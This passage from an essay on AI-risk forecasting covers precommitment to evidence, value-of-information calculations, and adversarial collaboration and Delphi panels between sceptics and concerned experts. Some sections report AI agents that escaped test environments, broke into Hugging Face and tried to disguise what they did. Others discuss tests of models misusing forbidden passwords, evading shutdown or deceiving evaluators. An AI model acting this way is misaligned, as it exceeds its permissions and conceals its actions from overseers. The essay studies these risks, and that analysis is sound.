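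Marking predictions as hits or misses also discards the forecaster's stated confidence. The ledger credits its one hit, the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had given it a probability of only "at least 16%". *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a forecast that gave a 60% chance of an AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but a calibrated forecaster is wrong about four in ten predictions made at 60%. The February scorecard for AI 2027 has faults, but it is more informative than either list because it covers the scenario's numerical predictions whether or not they proved accurate.

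### A model entry

The following invented entry shows how someone might register a prediction about a safety evaluation. The evaluation checks whether a model will use a password without permission when it can't finish a task any other way.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | Filed on 11 January 2027, before the first run, in a public registry that keeps every version |
| Prediction | Model A will use a forbidden password in fewer than 5% of runs. Probability: 80% |
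| Test | The exact version of Model A that the developer plans to release, in 40 listed scenarios with 10 runs each |
| Measure | The share of all 400 runs in which the model enters a forbidden password. Two outside graders read every transcript without seeing the forecast, and a third settles disagreements |
| Exclusions | None. The testers repeat any run that crashes and report how many did |
| Secondary measure | The share of runs in which the model says it suspects a test. This cannot change the main result |
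| Publication | The graders publish the result, the transcripts and any departures from this plan by 1 March 2027, whatever the outcome |

The number of runs matters because a small test can miss rare behaviour. A model that misuses passwords in 5% of runs has about a 36% chance of never doing so in 20 independent runs (0.95²⁰). Fixing the number in advance also prevents testers from stopping as soon as the results look good. The stated probability makes it possible to calculate a Brier score, which would be 0.04 if the prediction came true and 0.64 if it did not. The promise to publish provides the main advantage of a Registered Report, since a developer could otherwise run several evaluations and release only the most reassuring one.

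The entry would show whether the forecaster was right about Model A. She would have to separately write down any commitment to revise her broader beliefs if she was wrong.

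## Saying in advance what evidence would change one's mind

Two people can both put a 20% chance on a new model failing a safety test and still disagree about what a failure would mean. If the model fails, one may decide that catastrophe has become more likely, while the other calls it an ordinary software fault. To test a larger belief against the result, a person therefore has to predict the event and also state beforehand how far she would revise that belief if the event happened and if it did not.

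### How experts explain away failed forecasts

Unless people say in advance what evidence would change their minds, they can nearly always find a reason to keep their view. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock tracked how experts reacted when their conditional forecasts came true or failed. Those who had been wrong often used what he calls belief-system defences, which helped them stay confident.

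Some experts defend a failed forecast by saying it was almost right. One who expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could argue that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Others insist that they were wrong only about the timing and that the event is still coming. Others say that the forecast's conditions were not met, as when an advocate of rapid market reform replies that Russia never really tried it. Any of these defences may be true. But experts whose forecasts had come true rarely volunteered that they had almost been wrong, which suggests that experts used these defences partly because they were convenient.

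For his 2005 book, Tetlock also measured how far experts fell short of their own standards for changing their minds. He asked how confident they were in their view of a country, how likely an event was if that view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Suppose an expert is 80% confident and gives the event a 20% chance under her own view and 60% under the rival one. If it happens, Bayes' rule puts her confidence at (0.8 × 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 57%, so her own answers require a drop of 23 points. According to *Expert Political judgment*, an online chapter about the book, even the more flexible experts moved only about 59% of the required distance, which would leave this expert about two-thirds confident. Writing down a commitment evidently doesn't make people keep it, but Tetlock needed those commitments to measure the shortfall.

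Anyone who makes claims about AI can use the same defences. A forecaster who expected AI agents to cause a disaster by 2026 can say that they nearly did, that they will by 2028, or that companies were more careful than she had assumed. Someone who expected companies to keep their agents contained can describe an escape as a near miss. Both can rule out these replies by setting a deadline, listing their conditions and stating whether near misses count, all in advance.

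### Criteria fixed before the candidates appear

The experiment closest to a direct test is about hiring. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked people to judge male and female applicants for police chief, some with experience on the streets and others with more formal education. Evaluators shifted their idea of what the job required towards the credentials that the man happened to have. In a later experiment, the discrimination disappeared among evaluators who committed to the hiring criteria before learning the applicants' gender.

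People who judge AI risk have at least as much room to bend their criteria, since nobody agrees on what a dangerous model looks like. But Uhlmann and Cohen's evaluators chose their criteria without knowing which choice would favour the man. An AI company's employee already knows which answer would suit her, so she can choose a criterion that she expects never to be met, such as an AI killing a million people. The evaluators also made only one decision, in one sitting, and their careers didn't depend on it. The experiment is good evidence that people bend loose criteria when they haven't fixed a standard in advance, but much weaker evidence that someone with equity would set a fair standard or keep to it for five years.

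### Measuring a commitment

One way to expose an empty commitment is to ask for its probabilities. Suppose a researcher puts catastrophe at 10%. She thinks a certain test has a 20% chance of coming out badly, and says that a bad result would take her to 30% and a good one to 5%. She would move up 20 points with probability 0.2 and down 5 points with probability 0.8, so her expected shift is

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

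If she counts the downward move as negative, the total is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0. It has to be zero, because her present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after the test:

0.10 = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05.

Someone who expects to be more worried next year, on average, already has grounds to be more worried today. People often break this rule by saying that a bad result would raise their estimate but a good one wouldn't lower it. If the researcher thought a bad result had a 20% chance and would take her to 30%, while a good one would leave her at 10%, the average would be 14%, and she should be saying 14% now. For the same reason, a person who insists that no result could reassure her must accept that none could alarm her further.

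Criteria that are hard to meet look weaker by this measure than they sound. If she said that some terrible event would raise her estimate from 10% to 60%, but gave that event only a 1% chance, her expected shift would be one percentage point.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a related measure. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, write U for the outcome of interest, here extinction caused by AI, and c for the event that might change someone's mind. The value of information is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

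VOI = P(c) × KL[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) × KL[P(U|not c), P(U)],

where KL[q, p] = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

For the researcher with the 20% test, the two divergences are 0.154 and 0.017, so the value is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017 = 0.044. Unlike the expected shift, this formula gives extra weight to changes near 0% or 100%, so a move from 1% to 6% counts about 12 times as much as a move from 50% to 55%.

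People who are nearly certain can't expect to learn much, so McCaslin and colleagues divide a test's value by the value of learning the answer to U itself, which is the maximum possible. At a probability of 10%, that maximum is 0.325, and the researcher's test is worth about 14% of it.

Real indicators scored much lower. McCaslin and colleagues asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their probability of extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how each result would change their own probability. Among the questions compared with ten popular ones from public forecasting sites, the best was about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. It scored 6.3% of the maximum on average, while the best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

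Those figures are rough because they come from eight forecasters making quick guesses about tiny probabilities. They also show only how people expected to react, and Tetlock's results suggest that many will change their minds less than they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this as the questions begin to resolve in 2030. They also regret that their interviewers did not ask the experts how likely each event was, because without that number nobody can distinguish a serious commitment from one the expert never expected to have to keep.

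Saying in advance what evidence would not change one's mind can also be useful. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a data package from a study of sceptics and concerned experts, describes a sceptic with the alias Eve who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 3%. She gives a 15% chance to a set of severe cyberattacks by 2030, most of them relying on AI, and says that she would still be at 3% if they happened, so finding out whether they happen has no value of information for her forecast. Her critics know not to expect such attacks to persuade her, and they can ask her what would.

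### Published commitments

Few public statements about AI contain enough numbers for this calculation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend their view that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. In a footnote they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, that is, automates its own development. This is a real concession about an event that many people who worry about AI consider decisive. But they don't give a probability, say how much the event would change their view, or offer a test for deciding when it has happened. In the main text they also argue that limits outside the technology would hold even then.

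To use invented numbers, a full version might include a 15% chance of such automation by 2030 and a drop in their confidence in the thesis from 80% to 50% if it happened. Under the averaging rule, their confidence would then rise to about 85% if 2030 passed without it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are clearer about which evidence should not count. Their thesis is about how slowly people and institutions adopt AI, so they say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt it, and that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 should not make anyone believe it. They deserve credit for rejecting evidence that would have helped their case. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. AI systems have since roughly matched top forecasters, which is not enough to refute the prediction, and the guide gives no figure for how much a clear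 AI lead should reduce confidence in the wider thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor do plan to track when AI agents cross capability thresholds in various fields, and they expect this to test their claims further. If they named the thresholds and how they would revise their views when each was crossed, they would be committing in advance to change their minds.

Christiano came closer with his olympiad forecast. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold, which would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Under the averaging rule, he then had to lower it to about 23.7% if no AI won gold, which made the expected size of the shift 2.4 points. The commitment was modest and concerned the arrival of powerful AI rather than its danger, but anyone can check whether he keeps it.

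Worried experts have named things that would reassure them, most of them far in the future. One of the questions they found most informative is whether, by 2070, anyone will have built a highly capable general AI that does well on the best alignment tests and that surveyed experts consider aligned (roughly, pursuing the goals people intended). A system good at deceiving its testers might also pass, so a worried person could reasonably want more than test scores. But she could keep asking for more indefinitely unless she says now what would be enough.

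### Capability thresholds that companies rewrite

Frontier developers describe a dangerous capability and promise a response, such as tighter security or a pause, if a model reaches it. In principle, this constrains even an executive who has talked himself into optimism, because the promise applies whatever he believes. In practice, the company usually decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it can also change the threshold.

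OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its persuasion category and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, days before releasing its first model under that standard. In February 2026 the company gave up a 2023 promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, arguing that pausing alone would do little good while rivals continued.

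There are reasonable arguments for each change. The people who wrote the first versions were guessing about systems that did not yet exist, and a company that can never correct a bad threshold will write vague ones. But the companies made these changes as the old promises were becoming expensive to keep, when they had the most reason to find such arguments persuasive. Uhlmann and Cohen's evaluators similarly adjusted their criteria once they knew who the applicants were. A developer could limit the damage by announcing changes well before they took effect and by publishing how its next model fared under both the old and new rules.

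Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can be just as contentious. After OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack in July 2026, AI safety experts said the models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards at that level while a model is still in development, so the company had a lot at stake in whether the label applied.

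### The incidents of mid-2026

In that attack, the best-known of several incidents in which AI agents left their test environments, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirmed an AI-driven intrusion. People had discussed events like these for years, so we can get some idea from the incidents of who had committed to a conclusion.

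In 2024, McCaslin and colleagues included a question that closely matches July's events. It was about a "power-seeking warning shot", in which developers have to disable or destroy an AI after behaviour such as hacking or infiltrating important systems, with a cost threshold of $5 million. The superforecasters rated the question at 1.6% of the maximum value, fourth among those in the comparison. They had therefore said in advance that such an event would matter, although someone would still have to judge whether July's events met every condition.

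Other people had issued warnings without saying what evidence would change their minds. A Platformer column revisits interviews from three years earlier with Ajeya Cotra and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, and notes that several scenarios they described have since come true. They deserve credit for foresight, but people who were already worried had little to lose by treating the attack as important. They would have been more persuasive if they had also said how much a quiet 2026 would reassure them.

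Cotra did change her mind about what had happened. After helping to investigate the attack, she wrote that much of it had surprised her, including the number of agents involved, how they communicated and their attempts to disguise what they had done. The same column corrects its author's earlier account of why the agents attacked. Both are good examples of admitting error, but only about the facts of the case. Neither revision followed a rule set in advance, so nobody can tell whether it was too large or too small.

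Some people reacted before most of the facts were known. Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, urged readers on 23 July to put things in perspective. He works for a security company and could not have known what investigators would publish in August. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point out that the August findings were much worse than the first announcements implied. A good commitment would therefore also specify whose account counts and how long to wait for it.

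In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) admits that part of him had resisted thinking about the question, because a high estimate would bring moral responsibilities he would rather not have. He says he had also been too lazy to read about the July attack in detail, and so had missed its more disturbing aspects. By October he had abandoned his draft and started again. He needed a commitment to read the investigators' report when it came out, because a list of evidence that would change his mind would not have helped while he wasn't looking at any.

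Sceptics have sometimes unintentionally said what would change their minds. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander remembers critics who granted that AI might be dangerous if someone could "magically" find billions of dollars of computing power or scale up the systems a thousandfold. Companies then found the money by ordinary means. If those critics had written down what they would conclude in that case, they would now owe their readers a revision.

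### Evidence that nobody listed

Critics of this approach can object that evidence about AI is too varied to list in advance. The mid-2026 incidents partly support this objection. One popular forecasting question was whether an AI would escape containment by 2029, and the answer would be yes only if an AI ended up running on a second server without a person copying it there. An agent that broke into another company's systems but did not copy itself would not qualify, however alarming the break-in was. The low scores in McCaslin and colleagues' study also support the objection, since even the best question offered only a small fraction of what there was to learn.

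People who disagree may not want to list the same evidence. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes forecasters who break the same problem into different parts, so that a question central to one person's reasoning has no place in another's. Narayanan and Kapoor say this happened when Alexander responded to their essay. He treated self-improving AI as central to the dispute, and they did not.

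It can also be rational to keep a theory after a failed prediction. Gershman (2019) gives the example of Neptune. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and correctly proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In Gershman's Bayesian account, a surprising result should count mainly against whichever assumption was least certain beforehand. The astronomers' explanation was also testable, because it predicted where observers would find the planet. Someone who claims to have been "wrong only on timing" can make that claim testable too, by giving a new date and saying what she will conclude if the prediction fails again.

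In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He expects the basic disagreements to last until it is too late to change course. This is a strong argument against waiting to act until everyone accepts some decisive test. It isn't an argument against personal commitments, since someone who favours a pause today because she puts the risk at 50% can still say what evidence would lower her estimate to 20%.

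A short, incomplete list of decisive evidence can be useful as long as nobody treats it as the only evidence that counts. People still have to judge unlisted events as they always have. If a listed event happens and a person no longer thinks it matters, she can publish how she had said she would revise her view, how she actually revised it, and why the two differ.

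## Adversarial collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts

People who decide for themselves what evidence would settle a question can pick something they never expect to see. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and report its results jointly, so each side can object if the other makes such a choice.

### How the method works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered adversarial collaboration out of frustration with debates in which scholars talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. As Parker (2024) describes it in *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, opponents work out exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle the matter, jointly gather it, and publish the results whoever turns out to be right. They often appoint a neutral arbiter to settle arguments about the study's design.

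Suppose a sceptic and a worried researcher want to test whether a model deceives its users. The sceptic will object to a test that counts every false statement as a lie, and the worried researcher will object to one that any model could pass. Both have to object before seeing the results, when they can't yet tell which choices will help them. Neither needs to be impartial, because each has a reason to catch the other's bias. They may still miss a bias they share, and Parker thinks the method is poorly suited to disputes over values. A joint experiment could show how often a model deceives people, but not how much deception a company should tolerate before releasing the model.

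### Its record in other fields

Kahneman tried the method with Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and the three published the results in 2001. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about an error in which people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the error would disappear if researchers asked how many women out of 100 fit each description and removed an ambiguity in the word "and". After three joint experiments, the two still interpreted the evidence differently.

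A much larger test appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of two theories of consciousness, integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory, agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. Researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but the leading supporters did not abandon their theories.

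This seems to be typical. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects and asked whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated, often because each theory turned out to hold under different conditions. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent, and five people complained that their opponent had not changed their mind enough. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat. Motivated reasoning may survive even adversarial collaboration, or both sides may usually have been exaggerating beforehand, as one arbiter suggested.

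The method has a better record of improving studies. Most of the scholars rated their joint project above their other work, and none rated it lower. The arbiters could see how each team, working alone, would have made choices that led to confident and contradictory results. This evidence is weak because the scholars were judging their own work and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration took part. Still, it suggests that adversarial collaboration is better at giving readers a fairer test than at improving the beliefs of the people who run it.

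### The AI-risk study

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that ran in April and May 2023. It followed the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which months of debate had hardly changed anyone's mind about AI. Rosenberg and Karger also presented the work in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025).

Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters. The other 11 were safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The study defined this as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

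For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each of them had a call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Unlike Kahneman and Hertwig, they had no decisive experiment to run, so they spent much of their time looking for events before 2030 that might change their minds.

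The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate may have caused little of even this small movement. Individual sceptics moved in both directions, and their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to regulation or to people taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of those three went from 60% to 30%. There was no comparison group that followed the news without joining the debate, so nobody can separate the effect of the debate from the effect of the news.

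### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the lasting disagreement: the groups misunderstood each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things in the longer term, or disagreed about something more fundamental than AI.

The two groups showed little sign of misunderstanding each other. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other group gave. For example, the concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill every human, and the sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought nobody had worked out how to align a powerful AI.

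However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments omitted one of the main ones, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Sceptics tended to treat survival as the default and multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, while some of their opponents treated extinction as the default and multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for survival. People can repeat most of an opponent's arguments and still miss an assumption like this, so misunderstanding may explain some of the disagreement.

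### Looking for a question that would settle it

Different expectations for 2030 explained little of the disagreement. The participants estimated the probability of each of several dozen events and how high they would consider the risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated how high each person should consider the risk if the event did not happen. The table gives the median answers for five of the events.

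| Event by 2030 | Probability: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens / does not | Sceptics' risk if it happens / does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
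| A developer tries to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Of the events due by 2030, the most informative to each group would be a change of mind among people like themselves. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants trusted people like themselves, but not the other side, to change their minds only for good reasons. The participants probably didn't mean that they would copy their peers.

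The finding about replication and shutdown was the strongest candidate for bringing the groups together. The study illustrates it with two participants under the aliases Blake, a sceptic who put catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found the dangerous capabilities, Blake would barely move and Yael would rise to 30.5%, so the gap between them would grow from 22.7 to 30.3 percentage points. If the evaluators had not found them by the end of 2030, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then

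0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

about one point less than before. The study reports a reduction of 5.35% because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Most of the expected agreement would come from Yael being reassured if nothing happened. An alarming result would leave the two further apart in percentage points.

### What has happened since

The main question is whether METR or a similar project will find that the best models can plan their own replication, acquire resources effectively and avoid shutdown outside a controlled environment. There is no clear sign that any evaluator has found this yet. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes such a finding more likely, but a break-in does not by itself show that the agents involved could copy themselves or resist a shutdown.

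The wording may also cause problems. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post found several definitions confusing and thought one requirement was much harder to meet than the rest. The commenter said that meeting it would take a team of engineers for a frontier model that depends on specialised hardware.

The attack may have settled the question about disabling an AI, since autonomous hacking counts as seeking power. Whether it did depends on what the model cost and what OpenAI did with it afterwards. But the median sceptic had said that such an event would raise their estimate of the risk only to 0.2%.

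The answer to the mathematics question is almost certainly yes, now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem. Sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did, though both medians were 20% or lower. Yet by the participants' own estimates, this result should leave the two groups almost as far apart as before. This suggests that impressive new abilities may not end the argument about danger.

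All these conditional estimates are fragile. One question was about two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate of catastrophe, if the disasters happened, was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour, below the 25% they had started with. They also often said that new policies would not change their estimates much, but three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of policy.

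### Longer horizons and deeper assumptions

The groups agreed more about the long term. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or push average well-being below four out of ten within the next thousand years. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group placed most of this risk before 2100, with a median of 35% for that period, 3% for the following century and 1% for the remaining years. The sceptics' medians for the same periods were 7.6%, 12% and 20%.

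Both groups also thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics thought that some tasks would continue to need people, or that robots would take much longer to develop than software. The agreement over a thousand years is therefore less useful than it sounds, because a government deciding what to do this decade needs to know which date is closer to the truth. This agreement also depends on counting outcomes much milder than extinction.

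The two groups' forecasts reflected different ideas of what counts as a surprising claim. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments about the future often fail, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something much more intelligent.

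A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doubted that this was a general difference in worldview. The reader wrote that if the concerned group trusts long chains of argument only about AI, this may be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there is no precedent. Researchers could test whether the difference is general by asking the same people about other subjects, as Rosenberg and colleagues suggest.

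### Who took part and who paid

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI safety, paid for the study. Its staff recommended or approved the concerned experts, and under the resolution criteria its researchers would judge several of the questions, including whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The organisers asked the sceptics to read essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, and arranged question sessions for them with AI-risk experts from Google DeepMind, a British government agency and Open Philanthropy. They did not arrange equivalent readings and sessions on the sceptical case for the concerned group.

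If these arrangements had biased the forecasts, they would most likely have made the sceptics more worried. The sceptics hardly changed their forecasts, so the funding is a poor explanation for the main result. Recruitment matters more, because the organisers chose people from opposite ends of the debate and left out those in the middle, who might have been easier to persuade. The size of the gap therefore reflects how they chose the groups and doesn't show how far apart experts are in general.

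One of the commenters also thought the two sides had unequal motives, because people who work on AI safety are among the most important in history if the danger is real, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. That is a reasonable ground for suspecting bias in the concerned group, although superforecasters may also want to keep a reputation for not getting carried away. But more than half of the concerned group lowered their estimates, which a wish to feel important doesn't easily explain.

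### What the failure to converge means

Two people can see the same evidence, reason about it correctly and still disagree widely. The sceptics' 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, and the concerned group's 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a sceptic and a concerned participant learn of a test result that both consider ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by ten, which raises the sceptic's probability to about 1.2% and the concerned participant's to about 71%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 70, although neither is biased. Evidence would have to favour catastrophe by about 208 to 1 to bring the sceptic up to even 20%.

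Eight weeks of discussion could not supply evidence that strong. The participants mostly exchanged arguments about systems that nobody had built, and the best question they found for 2030 was expected to narrow their disagreement by only about one percentage point. Different starting points and a lack of decisive evidence are therefore enough to explain the result.

Motivated reasoning may also have contributed, perhaps by shaping participants' initial estimates. To detect it, researchers could randomly give each participant one of two reports on the same safety test, identical except that one gives a reassuring result and the other an alarming one, and ask how well the test was designed. If sceptics criticised the method more when the result was alarming, and concerned participants criticised it more when the result was reassuring, both groups would be judging the evidence by its conclusion.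 The 2023 study did not include this check.

### Opponents who agreed and were wrong

Convergence would not have shown that the participants' beliefs had become more accurate. Opponents can agree on something that turns out to be wrong, as a later meeting between two other camps shows.

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop on the future of AI. The attendees included Thomas Larsen, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario; Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a normal technology; and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted an essay with them and with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Arvind Narayanan. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

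The six writers still disagreed greatly about the long term. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The AI 2027 group thought superintelligence more likely than not within a decade. They had come closer to Kapoor and Narayanan on the short term partly by changing their forecasts. Since publishing the scenario, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that can do virtually everything people can from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen from 2031 to 2033.

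All six expected that in early 2029 the world would look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. The prediction about jobs has held up so far, but the one about discovery failed in mathematics within a year, when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. The writers had not made exceptions beforehand for mathematics or for problems chosen by people, though they could now argue for either. They also thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. That now looks, if anything, too cautious, because scores have risen so quickly on tests such as FrontierMath.

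Readers might reasonably trust a forecast more when people with opposite views endorse it, because bias towards either view is less likely to explain the agreement. But opponents can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same recent experience. The forecast's failure is more awkward for Kapoor and Narayanan, who expected slower progress, but it does not refute their thesis about slow adoption.

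The essay's agreement on policy may last longer. All six writers supported independent audits of frontier developers and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and opposed giving current AI systems control over critical infrastructure. They also wanted governments to watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI very rapidly. People can agree on measures like these even if they disagree about the odds of catastrophe. One sceptic in the 2023 study said that the response should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%.

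### Using AI to assist

AI could reduce the work of running adversarial collaborations. In the 2023 study, human moderators attended about 35 hour-long calls, and the researchers discarded 13 forecasts because they contradicted the participant's other answers. An AI assistant could point out such a contradiction while the participant could still correct it. It could also draft resolution criteria and look for cases in which the two sides would disagree about the outcome.

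Adversarial collaboration can also help find where a disagreement begins. Researchers have developed a way to extract the chain of premises behind a person's opinion from ordinary conversation, and applied it to interviews about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. The guests' views on existential risk and job losses differed mainly because they held different beliefs about what causes what. Opponents could use a map of those beliefs to choose which one to test first.

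An AI arbiter could favour the company that trained it, so both sides should approve the model and its instructions before it starts work. They should also be wary of an assistant trained to help people reach agreement, because it might suggest wording that both sides would sign even though no experiment could test it.

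## Anonymous surveys and expert panels

In an adversarial collaboration, participants have to defend a position in front of an opponent. An employee who privately doubts her company's safety claims may be unwilling to do this, because she could lose her job or her colleagues' goodwill, or attract abuse from strangers. An anonymous survey lets her answer without those risks. Such surveys can bring what people say closer to what they believe, but they don't correct beliefs that incentives have already distorted.

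Anonymity doesn't guarantee candour. In an anonymous survey, psychologists whose answers were scored with the Bayesian truth serum, a method that rewards honest answers, admitted to more misconduct than those whose answers weren't.

Surveys described as "anonymous" can offer different kinds of protection. In a confidential survey, the organisers know who gave each answer and agree not to tell. In a strictly anonymous one, nobody, including the organisers, can connect an answer to a person. With either kind, organisers can choose to publish only totals and averages, but in a small group even these can reveal individual answers, as when a company announces that all four members of its biology team consider a model unsafe.

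Confidential surveys require more trust than anonymous ones, since organisers know respondents' names and might leak them or have to surrender them to a court. But knowing the names makes it much easier to check respondents' identities, send reminders, and compare people's forecasts with what happened years later.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to pool experts' judgements without letting rank or personality decide the outcome. For example, a facilitator might ask seven experts how likely a frontier developer is to withhold a finished model for safety reasons next year.

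In the first round, each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The answers are 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 60%, so the median is 15%. The facilitator then sends everyone the median, the spread and the reasons, without names. The expert who answered 40% has pointed out that a new law makes it costly to release a model that fails certain tests, which most of the others had not considered. In the second round, the experts revise their answers to 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 40% and 50%. The facilitator asks the people furthest from the new median to defend their positions and circulates what they write. After a third round, the answers are 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 45%. The facilitator stops when the answers settle, often after three or four rounds, and reports the final median, here 25%.

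The group has moved towards the expert at 40%, who never changed her answer. In this method, knowledgeable people are supposed to hold firm while the rest move towards them. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a junior analyst with a good argument can persuade a professor, who can change position without embarrassment. But panellists may also move towards the median simply because it is the median, and then the answers converge without anyone learning anything.

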